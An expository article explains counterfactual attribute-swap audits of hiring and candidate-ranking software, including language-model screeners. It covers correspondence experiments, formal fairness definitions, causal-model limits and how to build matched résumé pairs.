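# Counterfactual tests for bias in hiring and candidate-ranking systems: what they can and cannot establish

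## What a counterfactual audit of a hiring system is

A counterfactual audit of a hiring system tests whether the system responds differently to the same application when the applicant appears to belong to a different group. The auditor takes an application, changes only a sign of the applicant's gender, race or other characteristic (most often the name), submits both versions, and compares the resulting scores, decisions or ranks. Social scientists developed this method, called an attribute-swap test, to study human employers by sending them fictitious applications. Auditors now use it on software that sorts candidates, including large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

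The test measures how a system responds to an edited input, which does not by itself establish whether the system is fair. An auditor who finds a difference has to show that the edit changed nothing else relevant, that the difference was not due to chance, and that employers should not allow differences of this kind. If the auditor finds no difference, they have to show that the test could have detected one.

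### From applications to a shortlist

Employers use software at many points in hiring. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, divide the process into four stages: sourcing, which assembles a pool of candidates; screening, which narrows it; selection, which covers interviews and offers; and evaluation, which assesses the people hired. They report that the average posting draws more than 100 candidates. Systems that rank candidates mostly work in sourcing and screening.

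Such a system often begins by putting every document into a common format. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) describes a design in which a language model extracts the role, skills, education and a few other fields from the job description and then from each résumé. This matters to an auditor because the format has no field for a name, so changing the name can alter the candidate's score only by altering what the language model extracts.

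An embedding model then converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of fit between candidate *i* and job *j* is the cosine of the angle between their two vectors:

$$s(i,j) = \frac{\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j}{\|\mathbf{e}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{e}_j\|}$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The system ranks candidates by score and shortlists the top *K*. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that uses this kind of matching to pick about 150 candidates per vacancy. A recruiter typically reviews about 50 of them, so the exact score hardly matters for everyone else.

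A language model can do the judging instead. It is given the job description and the application, and it answers in the form its instructions (the prompt) specify. The applicant-tracking system in *MLAR* (2025) uses Google's Gemini model to score each résumé from 0 to 100. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5 and treated candidates above a chosen threshold as selected. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen.

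A language model can also rank candidates against each other, in which case a candidate's place depends on who else is in the batch. In *ConFit v3* (2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues had a language model reorder an embedding model's top 20 résumés a few at a time, working up from the bottom. They used embeddings first because ranking tens of thousands of résumés takes too much compute with a language model but little with embeddings, though embeddings don't provide reasons for the ranking. LinkedIn's search for people and jobs works similarly at a larger scale. Embeddings retrieve the candidates, a small language model reorders the top 250, and business rules are applied last (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, *Semantic Search At LinkedIn*, 2026). An auditor who tests only the language model in such a system misses the candidates that the embedding stage has already dropped.

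### Legal and statistical terms

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, race, age or disability, on the basis of which the law restricts unequal treatment. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, sex, colour, religion and national origin, and a separate statute protects people aged 40 and over. A proxy is another feature that correlates with the protected attribute. A career break is a proxy for gender, and Fabris and colleagues note that names and spoken languages on a CV may correlate strongly with a migration background. The attribute-swap test also relies on a proxy, because the auditor cannot change anyone's race, only the text from which a reader would infer it.

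American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that selects one group at a substantially lower rate without adequate justification. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought a lawsuit of each kind in 2019. It alleged disparate treatment by a retail chain after employees at two shops told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. It also alleged that a trucking company's physical abilities test, which every applicant had to take, had a disparate impact on women.

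The usual statistic for disparate impact is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the system shortlists 60 of the men (30%) and 40 of the women (20%). The impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have this ratio calculated and published, but, as Gaebler and colleagues note, it doesn't require them to act on a low ratio.

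An impact ratio compares different people, so it cannot separate bias in the system from differences between the applicants. It also depends on the cutoff for passing. Gaebler and colleagues had a language model rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas. When only the top rating counted as passing, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. When the cutoff was one point lower, White applicants passed more often, and when it was lower still, the groups passed at nearly the same rate. These estimates were imprecise.

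Auditors use an attribute-swap test to investigate the cause of the gap, which the ratio of 0.67 does not show. In the example above, the auditor could resubmit the 200 women's applications under men's names. If the system now shortlists 60 of them, the names account for the whole gap. If it shortlists 40 again, the names account for none of it and the cause lies elsewhere in the applications. For example, the women in this pool may have less of the experience that the job requires, or the system may mark down career breaks.

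### Experiments on human employers

The attribute-swap test descends from the correspondence experiment, in which researchers send matched fictitious applications to real employers and compare callbacks. Researchers needed it because labour statistics cannot show discrimination directly. Any gap in pay or hiring might reflect things that employers know about applicants but surveys don't record. Some researchers had sent matched pairs of trained actors to interviews, one White and one from a minority, but training cannot make two people identical, and the actors knew the study's purpose. Paper applications avoid both problems, and British researchers were sending them by 1970.

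*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) reports the best-known experiment. In 2001 and 2002, the researchers sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent four résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one in each pair a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively African-American name. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped any that people surveyed in public places in Chicago didn't associate with the intended race. Résumés with White names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with African-American names 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, or about 50% more callbacks for White names. The researchers equate this gain to about eight additional years of experience.

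The effect of the name also depended on the quality of the résumé. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. An audit that used only weak résumés would have found a smaller gap than one that used only strong ones.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a scale that let them examine individual companies. They sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large firms, up to eight applications per job and up to 125 jobs per firm. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. (Gao and colleagues cite it as 1.6 points, which is not the headline estimate.)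 Firms differed widely. The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, which concealed discrimination against women at some firms and against men at others.

The 2004 callback rates give an impact ratio of 0.67, well under the four-fifths line, while the 2022 rates give 0.92, well above it. But Kline and colleagues hold that an employer whose decision to contact an applicant depends on perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment, whatever the ratio. The average gap in their data is small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and they identify 23 firms as likely discriminators against Black applicants.

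Both studies are limited by having people as their subjects. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so the 2004 experiment never sent any employer the same résumé twice. Assigning names at random makes the two sets of résumés alike on average, so the experiment can estimate the average effect of a name, but not what would have happened to any one résumé under the other name. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, about 8.4% of advertisements produced more callbacks for White names and 3.5% produced more for African-American names. The second figure does not prove that some employers preferred African-American applicants, since the résumés each employer compared also differed in other ways. The experiments also ended at the first contact, so nobody was interviewed or hired.

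### What changes when the evaluator is software

Software does not notice a duplicate unless someone has built it to. An auditor can submit one application under two names to the same evaluator, in the same state, and observe both outcomes. For application *i* with signs *a* and *b*, the score shift is simply

$$d_i = s_i(b) - s_i(a)$$

and the auditor has it for every application, not only on average. The procedure is also cheap. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of their 801 applications, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and put them to eight language models. Gao and colleagues put 24,024 pairs to each of fourteen.

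A language model may answer the same question differently each time. Chekin and colleagues asked one model five times about each of 5,000 pairings of a résumé with a vacancy, covering eight features such as job title and seniority. Depending on the feature, all five answers agreed in 86.7% to 98.7% of cases. For the least stable feature, the answers differed in more than one case in eight, even though nothing had been edited. An auditor who submitted each version of a résumé only once could mistake some of that variation for an effect of the name. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. That makes the answers repeatable, but a deployed system may use another setting.

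A model's output may also vary with the wording of the application or of the model's instructions, whether or not the change has to do with gender or race. Gaebler and colleagues checked the instructions by having a model translate their prompt into a foreign language and back four times. The estimated effects of race and gender changed only modestly. This is reassuring for their prompt and task, but a different system would need its own check.

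An audit result applies to a particular version of a particular system, so it matters what the auditor tested. Kline and colleagues measured decisions that real companies made. Gaebler and colleagues built their own evaluator, and as far as they knew, the school district used no such software. Even a test of a deployed system may cover only one of several stages and leave out a recruiter's later review. Software also changes. Chekin and colleagues retrain their model as recruiters' feedback arrives, and Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap differed in size and even direction from one language model to another.

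### The steps of an audit

An audit involves six steps, and each rests on a premise that the auditor should be ready to defend.

1. Choose the fairness standard. The auditor decides in advance what would count as a failure: any effect of the name on the rating, for instance, or a selection rate for one group far below another's, or a breach of one of the formal definitions that computer scientists have proposed.
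2. Build the pairs. The edit must change the sign of the attribute and nothing else that bears on the job, and the evaluator must be able to pick the sign up.
3. Query the system. Both versions should go in by the route that a real application takes, with the same instructions and the same competitors. Any departure from real use needs an argument that it makes no difference.
4. Measure the change. This may be the score shift, a changed decision, or the number of places that the candidate moves, and it should be something that affects who gets through.
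5. Separate the effect from noise. The auditor repeats the queries and also tries benign edits, changes of wording that should not affect the assessment. Planting a bias of known size shows whether the test can detect one.
6. Reach a verdict. The measurement goes back to the standard from the first step, along with any justification that the employer offers.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this sequence at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Language models write the résumés and insert the signs of identity, an embedding model ranks the candidates, and a program computes nine metrics and labels each result pass, investigate or fail. In the paper's worked example, one borderline result was for the neutral résumés, which had no signs of identity inserted. A borderline result can evidently reflect a weakness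 in the ranker that is unrelated to any protected attribute.

In an invented example, a school uses a language model to rate applicants for a teaching post from 1 to 5 and interviews those who score 4 or more. The auditor's standard is that an applicant's gender should make no difference to the rating. She takes a real application from a woman, makes a second version with a man's first name, "Mr." for "Ms." and matching pronouns, and confirms that the model, when asked, infers the intended gender from each. She submits each version 20 times. The woman's version averages 3.9 and reaches the interview threshold in 13 runs, while the man's averages 4.2 and reaches it in 17. But chance alone would produce a gap of four or more runs, in either direction, in about a quarter of such comparisons, and replacing "managed a class of 28" with "ran a class of 28" moves the average by 0.2, nearly as much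 as the 0.3 difference between the versions. She therefore can't conclude anything from this one application. She repeats the procedure on several hundred applications, and the man's version still scores 0.3 higher on average, while the average effect of harmless wording changes is close to zero. This shows that the gender cues affect the rating, so the system fails her standard. To find out whether the school interviews women at a lower rate than men, she would also need data on the real applicants and their results.

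## Choosing the fairness standard the test should check

Before building a test, an auditor has to decide what "the result should not depend on gender" means, because a system can pass under one meaning and fail under another. Suppose that the women who apply for a job have two years less experience on average than the men, because more of them have taken time off to raise children. The auditor could compare a woman with a man who has the same experience, or with the man she would have been, who would have had two more years of it (though some philosophers doubt that this second comparison makes sense). A third option is to compare the shares of women and men who reach the shortlist.

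### The formal definitions

Let $A$ be the protected attribute, with $A = 1$ for women and $A = 0$ for men, and let $X$ be everything else in the application. The system computes a score $s(X, A)$ and shortlists the applicant ($D = 1$) if the score reaches a cutoff. $Y = 1$ means the applicant would do the job well.

*Invariance to an attribute swap* means that changing the attribute alone never changes the score:

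$$s(x, 1) = s(x, 0) \quad \text{for every } x$$

*Fairness through unawareness* means that the system does not use the attribute, so that $s(x, a) = f(x)$. This is algebraically the same as invariance, but in practice unawareness concerns how the vendor built the system, while invariance concerns how it behaves. A system can read names and still be invariant to them. If it never receives names, it passes a name swap automatically, even if the rest of the application reveals the applicant's gender.

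*Demographic parity* means that the system shortlists both groups at the same rate, and *equal opportunity* means that it does so among the people who would do the job well:

$$P(D = 1 \mid A = 1) = P(D = 1 \mid A = 0)$$

$$P(D = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = 1) = P(D = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = 1)$$

Both of these compare different people. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a definition that compares a person with herself. An output is counterfactually fair if she would have received the same one in a world where she belonged to a different group. With $S$ for the output and $U$ for background factors that the attribute does not cause, the condition is

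$$P(S_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(S_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

for every output $y$ and every alternative value $a'$. Both sides concern the same applicant, with the file $x$ and the attribute $a$ that she really has. The subscript $A \leftarrow a'$ means that the attribute takes the value $a'$ and that everything it causes changes accordingly. The calculation has three steps. The auditor infers the applicant's background factors from her file (abduction), sets the attribute to the other value (action), and works out what her file would then have contained and what the system would have returned (prediction).

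This condition rules out every influence of the attribute, including some that many people accept. The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower admission rate overall because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, regard an effect through the choice of department as fair. They require only that the decision be the same had gender been different along the unfair causal paths. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, write the condition as

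$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\Pi, A, a'} \mid W] = \mathbb{E}[D \mid W]$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of unfair paths, and $D_{\Pi, A, a'}$ is the decision when the attribute switches to $a'$ along those paths and keeps its real value along the others. $W$ is the information that the compared applicants have in common. If $\Pi$ contains every path and $W$ is the whole file, the condition becomes counterfactual fairness.

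Somebody has to choose $\Pi$, and the choice depends on the job. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) points out that a fitness test may be a fair reason for hiring fewer women on a construction site but not in an accounting office. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two default positions. A sceptic objects to every path from the attribute to the result unless it runs through a feature that justifies it, such as the choice of department, while a benevolent observer objects only to paths that run through a proxy, such as a name.

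### Two systems with opposite verdicts

Suppose that an applicant's experience, in years, is

$$X = 10 - 2A + U$$

$U$ covers all other differences in experience between applicants. Let it have the same distribution in both groups, with a mean of zero. Men then average ten years of experience and women eight.

System one scores each applicant $5X$. It ignores gender, so it passes the swap test, but it fails counterfactual fairness. A woman with $U = 0$ has eight years of experience and scores 40. Had she been a man, she would have had ten years and scored 50. The gap is 10 points for every applicant, because substituting for $X$ turns the score into $50 - 10A + 5U$.

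System two scores $5X + 10A$, which adds ten points for women, so the same woman scores 50. If the auditor changes her gender but leaves her eight years alone, the score drops to 40, and System two fails the swap test by 10 points. Had she been a man, however, she would have had ten years and no bonus, and would also have scored 50. Substituting for $X$ gives $50 + 5U$, which does not depend on gender, so System two is counterfactually fair.

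Under path-specific fairness, the verdict depends on whether the path from gender through experience is acceptable. If it is, only the direct effect of gender counts, so System one passes and System two fails. If it isn't, Chiappa and Gillam's method would correct the woman's experience to the ten years she would have had and then score her at five points a year, which gives the same result as System two.

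For the two group standards, suppose $U$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of two years and the cutoff is 50. System one shortlists 50% of the men and 16% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.32, although it passes the swap test perfectly. System two shortlists 50% of each group.

Whether a system satisfies equal opportunity depends on what makes someone good at the job. If the job requires at least ten years of experience, both systems satisfy it, because both shortlist every capable applicant of either gender. System two also shortlists the 34% of women who have between eight and ten years of experience and who, on this assumption, would struggle. If the job requires a $U$ of zero or more, perhaps because $U$ reflects diligence, System one shortlists every capable man but only 32% of capable women. System two shortlists every capable applicant of either gender, so only System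 two satisfies equal opportunity in this case.

An ordinary regression could produce System two. Suppose that job performance equals $50 + 5U$, so gender does not affect it. An employer who fits a linear regression of performance on experience and gender will get exactly $5X + 10A$, because the bonus offsets the two years of experience lost because of gender. Kusner and colleagues prove the general result for an insurer that predicts accidents from a preference for red cars. In their example, leaving out the protected attribute makes the predictions unfair. An employer could still hardly adopt System two without legal advice, since it treats applicants differently because of their gender.

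### Why audit papers equate an edited résumé with Kusner's counterfactual

Audit papers often present the attribute-swap test as a test of counterfactual fairness. Yashwant and colleagues state Kusner's definition correctly, as changing the attribute while holding fixed whatever it does not cause, and then write that it "maps almost directly" onto their pairs of résumés. But their pairs also hold qualifications fixed, and gender may well have affected those. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, sets an applicant's protected attributes and their close proxies to the values of the privileged group, rescores the application and takes the difference:

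$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x_{P \to 0})$$

Barach describes a decision that changes under this edit as the individual-level analogue of Kusner's criterion, but acknowledges that the method learns no causal model. Results on public data about incomes and criminal reoffending show the gap between the method and the criterion. Correcting the decisions that the method flagged raised the impact ratio substantially but not to parity, because the features counted as merit were still correlated with the protected attributes.

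The wording of the definition encourages confusion about what else changes with the attribute. Kusner and colleagues' informal summary describes a world in which the individual belonged to a different group, without specifying what else would differ. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a world in which only the attribute has changed, "everything else remaining equal", but then gives the correct formula, which holds much less constant. American courts use similar language. In 1996 a federal appeals court said the central question in a discrimination case was whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same".

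Nabi and Shpitser show that the court's wording corresponds to a different quantity, the natural direct effect. For a woman it compares her result with that of a man who has her qualifications:

$$\mathbb{E}[S(0, X(1))] - \mathbb{E}[S(1, X(1))]$$

Here $X(1)$, the experience she has as a woman, is the same in both terms. The effect is zero for System one and −10 for System two, as in the swap test. Nabi and Shpitser cite Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with names as an expression of the same idea. A name swap is therefore a reasonable test of path-specific fairness with only the direct path in $\Pi$. It tests counterfactual fairness only if gender has affected nothing else in the file that the system uses. In the example, the −2 would have to be zero.

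Kilbertus and colleagues offer a definition that fits the name swap still more closely, because it concerns the proxy and not the attribute behind it. A system with output $R$ shows no proxy discrimination if

$$P(R \mid do(P = p)) = P(R \mid do(P = p'))$$

for any two values of the proxy $P$, where $do(P = p)$ means that someone sets the proxy to $p$ from outside. Even here there is a catch. If earlier employers turned an applicant down because of her name, then the name helped to shorten her work history. A different name from the start of her career would have given her a different résumé, whereas an auditor who edits the name today leaves the short history in place.

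### What the causal model must contain

To work out the woman's score as a man, the auditor needed the equation for $X$. Kusner and colleagues require an equation for every observed feature that the attribute affects, relating the feature to its causes. They demonstrated their method on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from admission test scores and earlier grades. In one version, race, sex and an unobserved variable called knowledge produced all three. In the other, each score was an effect of race and sex plus a personal remainder, and the prediction used only the remainders. The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all the information, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.929 for the first fair version and 0.918 for the second. A hiring auditor would have to model far more than test scores and grades, since gender may affect job titles, gaps in employment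 and the way applicants describe their work.

Data alone cannot confirm the model. Using the equation $X = 10 - 2A + U$ means assuming that a woman with two years more than the average woman would, as a man, have had two years more than the average man. Suppose instead that she has separate values of $U$ as a woman and as a man, with correlation $\rho$. Every value of $\rho$ fits the same records, because nobody has a career under both genders. Even an experiment that assigned gender at random would not reveal $\rho$. Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable and recommend treating them as provisional conjectures.

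Path-specific fairness has the same problem. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) note in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* that estimates of path-specific effects generally rely on the correct causal model and on independent noise terms. They conclude that the conditions for such estimates did not hold in experiments on census data by Nabi and Shpitser and, in a 2019 paper, by Chiappa.

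### Whether counterfactual fairness reduces to demographic parity

An auditor who could compare selection rates instead would not need a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two standards are basically equivalent. They prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, provided that its background factors are independent of the attribute. For example, system two's score, $50 + 5U$, has the same distribution among women and men because $U$ does.

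They also argue that any predictor with demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. In the proof, they treat the predictor's own output as the background factor. A new predictor that returns this factor cannot respond to a change of gender, so it meets the definition. On the law school data, they tested two simple methods that give each student the same relative position in the whole population as she had within her own group. Both satisfied parity, with errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the version based on knowledge. Both methods also kept the order of students within each group, which Kusner's methods did not.

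In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) defends the original definition, which he co-wrote. He objects that the proof confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause, and he gives a counterexample that carries over to System two. For example, System two gives a score of 60 to a woman with ten years of experience, two more than the average woman. If $\rho = 1$, she would have had twelve years as a man and still scored 60. If $\rho = 0.5$, she would have had eleven years on average and scored about 55. System two shortlists women and men at equal rates whatever $\rho$ is, but it is counterfactually fair only if $\rho = 1$. Silva adds that counterfactual fairness can also fail to imply demographic parity, for instance when a predictor uses features that precede the attribute and are associated with it.

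Silva is right on the point that matters for an audit. Rosenblatt and Witter say that they start without a causal model and may build one of their choice, and their theorem holds under that condition. An auditor cannot choose the causal model, because gender has affected the applicants' careers in some particular way, whether or not anyone knows how.

Their result still gives the auditor a one-sided check. If the background factors are independent of gender and the system is built only on them, the auditor can conclude from unequal selection rates that the system is not counterfactually fair, but can conclude nothing from equal rates. The independence assumption can fail among job applicants, however, because they choose whether to apply. If women with short work histories tend not to apply, the women in the pool will have a higher average $U$ than the men. System two will then shortlist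 women at a higher rate and still be counterfactually fair.

### The cost of imposing causal fairness

An auditor who fails a system for breaching counterfactual fairness is in effect recommending a system that satisfies it. Nilforoshan and colleagues studied what such systems would do. In their example, a college can admit a fixed share of applicants and knows each one's race and test score. The value of admitting an applicant is her chance of graduating, plus a bonus $\lambda \geq 0$ if she belongs to an underrepresented group. Decision-makers may disagree about how large $\lambda$ should be.

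Their first theorem states that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated. This means that there is another policy, within the same limit on places, that every one of these decision-makers would prefer. The theorem assumes that they agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on the order of applicants within each group, so they differ only in how they weigh one group against another. It also assumes that the values of applicants, real and counterfactual, vary continuously instead of bunching at a few points. "Almost every" is meant in the technical sense that exceptions exist but make up a negligible part of all possible distributions.

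In a simulation of college admissions with 100,000 applicants, the best policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness was a lottery. It gave every applicant the same chance of admission, regardless of race or score, and produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could have had with a different policy.

A second theorem explains the lottery. It assumes that the file can take finitely many values, that all of them occur, and that fairness must hold separately for each. The crucial assumption is that a person with any given file might have had any other file as a member of the other group. Fairness requires the applicant with the best chance of admission to have a chance equal to the average over all the files she might have had in the other group. Since none of those files can carry a higher chance than hers, the average can equal hers only if they all carry the same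 chance. Applying the condition again to any of those files extends the result to everyone. If the file also contains something that race does not affect, such as age in the paper's example, admission may depend only on that.

Nilforoshan and colleagues point out an exception that covers the example of the two systems. If changing the attribute shifts everyone's score by the same constant, then separate cutoffs for the two groups are counterfactually fair. System two with a cutoff of 50 amounts to requiring ten years from men and eight from women. But the exception holds only if $\rho = 1$. With any weaker correlation, only a lottery would pass, so the choice between a workable rule and a lottery depends on a number that nobody can measure. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare in practice.

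These theorems are a stronger objection to the standard if one judges a rule by its results. Someone who thinks it wrong to let past discrimination count against an applicant may accept a worse result to avoid it. Silva also argues that counterfactual fairness was meant to constrain predictions, and that an institution can bring in other aims when it turns predictions into decisions. He adds that predicting the outcome accurately is a doubtful goal if the outcome itself reflects unfair treatment. These replies apply mainly to the first theorem. The lottery is a more practical problem, because an auditor who applies counterfactual fairness strictly to shortlisting decisions will fail nearly every system an employer could use. The swap test avoids this problem because, with only the direct path in $\Pi$, the second theorem merely requires decisions to depend on the rest of the file, which is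 fairness through unawareness.

### Which standard each audit design can test

Records of past decisions cannot show which path gender's influence took. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two different causal structures can generate identical data, so no statistic calculated from the data can generally distinguish influence through a feature that justifies the decision from influence that bypasses it. An auditor who needs to know the path has to alter the applications or assume a causal model.

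| Audit design | Standard it can test | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the name and other signs of gender | Invariance to an attribute swap; path-specific fairness for the direct path | Evidence that the system picks up the signs |
| Inspect the system's inputs | Fairness through unawareness | Access to the inputs, and a search for less obvious signs |
| Change a related feature, such as a career break | Path-specific fairness for the path through that feature | A reason to call the path unfair, and an estimate of how gender affects the feature |
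| Compare shortlisting rates among real applicants | Demographic parity | The applicants' gender |
| Compare shortlisting rates among capable applicants | Equal opportunity | A measure of who is capable that covers rejected applicants too |
| Rebuild each application as it would have been | Counterfactual fairness | A full causal model |

Combining test designs can narrow down the source of a gap between groups. Gaebler and colleagues calculated impact ratios, swapped names, and also gave the model applications with names and pronouns removed. Removing them had little effect on the impact ratios, which suggests that most of the differences between groups came from the rest of the application.

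The same metric can test different standards depending on the résumés used to calculate it. Yashwant and colleagues report impact ratios and equal opportunity alongside score shifts, but calculate them all on résumés that differ only in the inserted sign. The groups therefore have the same qualifications, so the impact ratio only shows whether the sign matters on average. System one would get a ratio of 1 on matched pairs and 0.32 on the real applicants.

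Another reason equal opportunity is difficult to test on real applicants is that employers learn how well people perform only after hiring them. The auditor therefore needs other evidence about the applicants the system rejected.

To test counterfactual fairness, an auditor would change more than the name. For the woman with eight years of experience, the second application would have a man's name and ten years of experience. System two would pass that test but still not be counterfactually fair if the true effect of gender on her career was one year or four, instead of two.

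## Building pairs of applications that differ in one respect

To build the pairs, an auditor must choose which résumés to start from, which sign of gender or race to put in them, and how many of each to use. She must then check that the system detects the sign and that the edit did not change the applicant's qualifications.

### Real, adapted and invented résumés

Real applications vary in quality and style as a system's actual input does, so results from them are relevant to an actual pool of applicants. Changing only the name is seldom enough, though, because other details may contradict the new one. Gaebler and colleagues, who obtained teaching applications through a public records request, also removed mentions of a husband or wife and references to ethnic background. A women's college or a historically Black college would also have indicated the applicant's gender or race, so they replaced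 every college with one of three large Texas universities of similar standing, picked at random.

Even after this editing, a simple statistical model could predict the real applicants' race and gender quite accurately from the text. The remaining hints are the same in both versions of an application, so they cannot make the scores differ on their own. But they can weaken the signal from the name if a man's name heads an application that otherwise reads like a woman's.

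Invented résumés avoid this problem. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 2,350 artificial CVs for each of six occupations in Mexico. A program drew the employers, schools and skills at random from lists suited to the occupation, without regard to gender, so the rest of the CV held no hints about it. But every candidate had two previous jobs and five to seven years of experience, so the experiment cannot show how the model treats beginners or people with longer careers. Résumés written by a language model read more naturally than random draws, but the model may alter the qualifications when it adds the sign of identity.

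An auditor who has access to an employer's past applications should probably adapt those, because the audit's findings will be about that employer. Invented résumés are easier to publish and let the auditor control exactly how strong each candidate is.

### Names, pronouns, statements and affiliations

Nearly every application includes a name, and changing it alters only a word or two. Pronouns and titles indicate gender more clearly than names do, but they rarely appear in a résumé. Gaebler and colleagues could use pronouns and titles because their applications included interview transcripts, in which teachers often quoted what students or colleagues had said about them.

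Stating a candidate's group explicitly leaves less doubt about which group is meant. Cruz and colleagues changed both the first name and a gender field. This suits systems whose application forms have such a field, but it may give misleading results for other systems. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) cites earlier research finding that language models respond more favorably to an explicit mention of a group than to the same information conveyed indirectly.

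Testers can also vary an applicant's affiliations. Yashwant and colleagues cite an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". Swapping first names would not have revealed this. But being captain of the women's chess club is also evidence of leadership and an interest in chess, so the other version should mention the men's chess club rather than omit the line.

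Age is harder to isolate. Cruz and colleagues changed the stated age and kept the rest of the CV the same. But if a CV lists six years of experience, an age of 55 leaves about three decades unexplained, and a lower score might be due to that gap rather than to age. Filling the gap with jobs would change the qualifications. The auditor has to accept one of these flaws and report which one.

### One attribute at a time, or several

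Suppose that a system deducts 4 points from Black men and treats everyone else alike. An auditor who starts from a White man's résumé and changes one attribute at a time will find a loss of 4 points for race and none for gender. If she adds the two effects, she will wrongly conclude that Black women lose 4 points as well. To find the error she needs all four combinations, from which she can calculate the interaction:

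$$[s(\text{Black woman}) - s(\text{White woman})] - [s(\text{Black man}) - s(\text{White man})]$$

Here the difference is 0 − (−4), or 4 points. It would be zero if there were no interaction. The number of versions needed rises quickly with the number of attributes. With five attributes that have two values each, the auditor needs 6 versions of every résumé if she changes one attribute at a time, and 32 if she tries every combination.

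The worst choice is to change several attributes at once without testing the combinations in between, because the auditor cannot tell which attribute caused an effect. Yashwant and colleagues describe their design as inserting one characteristic at a time, but each of their nine variants differs from the reference résumé in two to four of five characteristics. The largest score shift, a small gain, was for older women with a disability, and it is impossible to tell from this design which of the three characteristics produced it. Eight of the nine variants also added a second language, which many employers would count as a qualification.

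### What else a name conveys

Employers can infer more from a name than the auditor intends, and the clearest evidence concerns social class. Gaddis, a sociologist, used New York birth records to find names that were equally likely to belong to children of Black mothers but differed in the mothers' education. About 92% of boys named DaQuan or Jabari had Black mothers, but only 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'. For *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017), he asked 7,881 people which race they associated with such names. They recognised a Black name as Black 91.8% of the time if it came from the quarter of names with the least educated mothers, but only 59.5% of the time if it came from the quarter with the most educated.

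An auditor who selects the names that signal race most clearly also selects names common among less educated families. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, surveyed 11,530 Americans across five surveys and found that they attributed less education, lower incomes and a lower social class to Black and Hispanic names than to White ones. The gap in perceived class between Black and White names remained when respondents were told that the person had a degree from a state university, but narrowed considerably when the degree was from an Ivy League university.

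People may notice the class a name suggests without acting on it. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers in their experiment inferred class from names, and Butler and Homola's *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017) defends using such names on similar grounds. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues concede that their surveys prompted people to think about class, whereas hiring managers get no such prompt. None of this evidence concerns software, so an auditor cannot assume that a language model ignores class because employers in 2001 apparently did.

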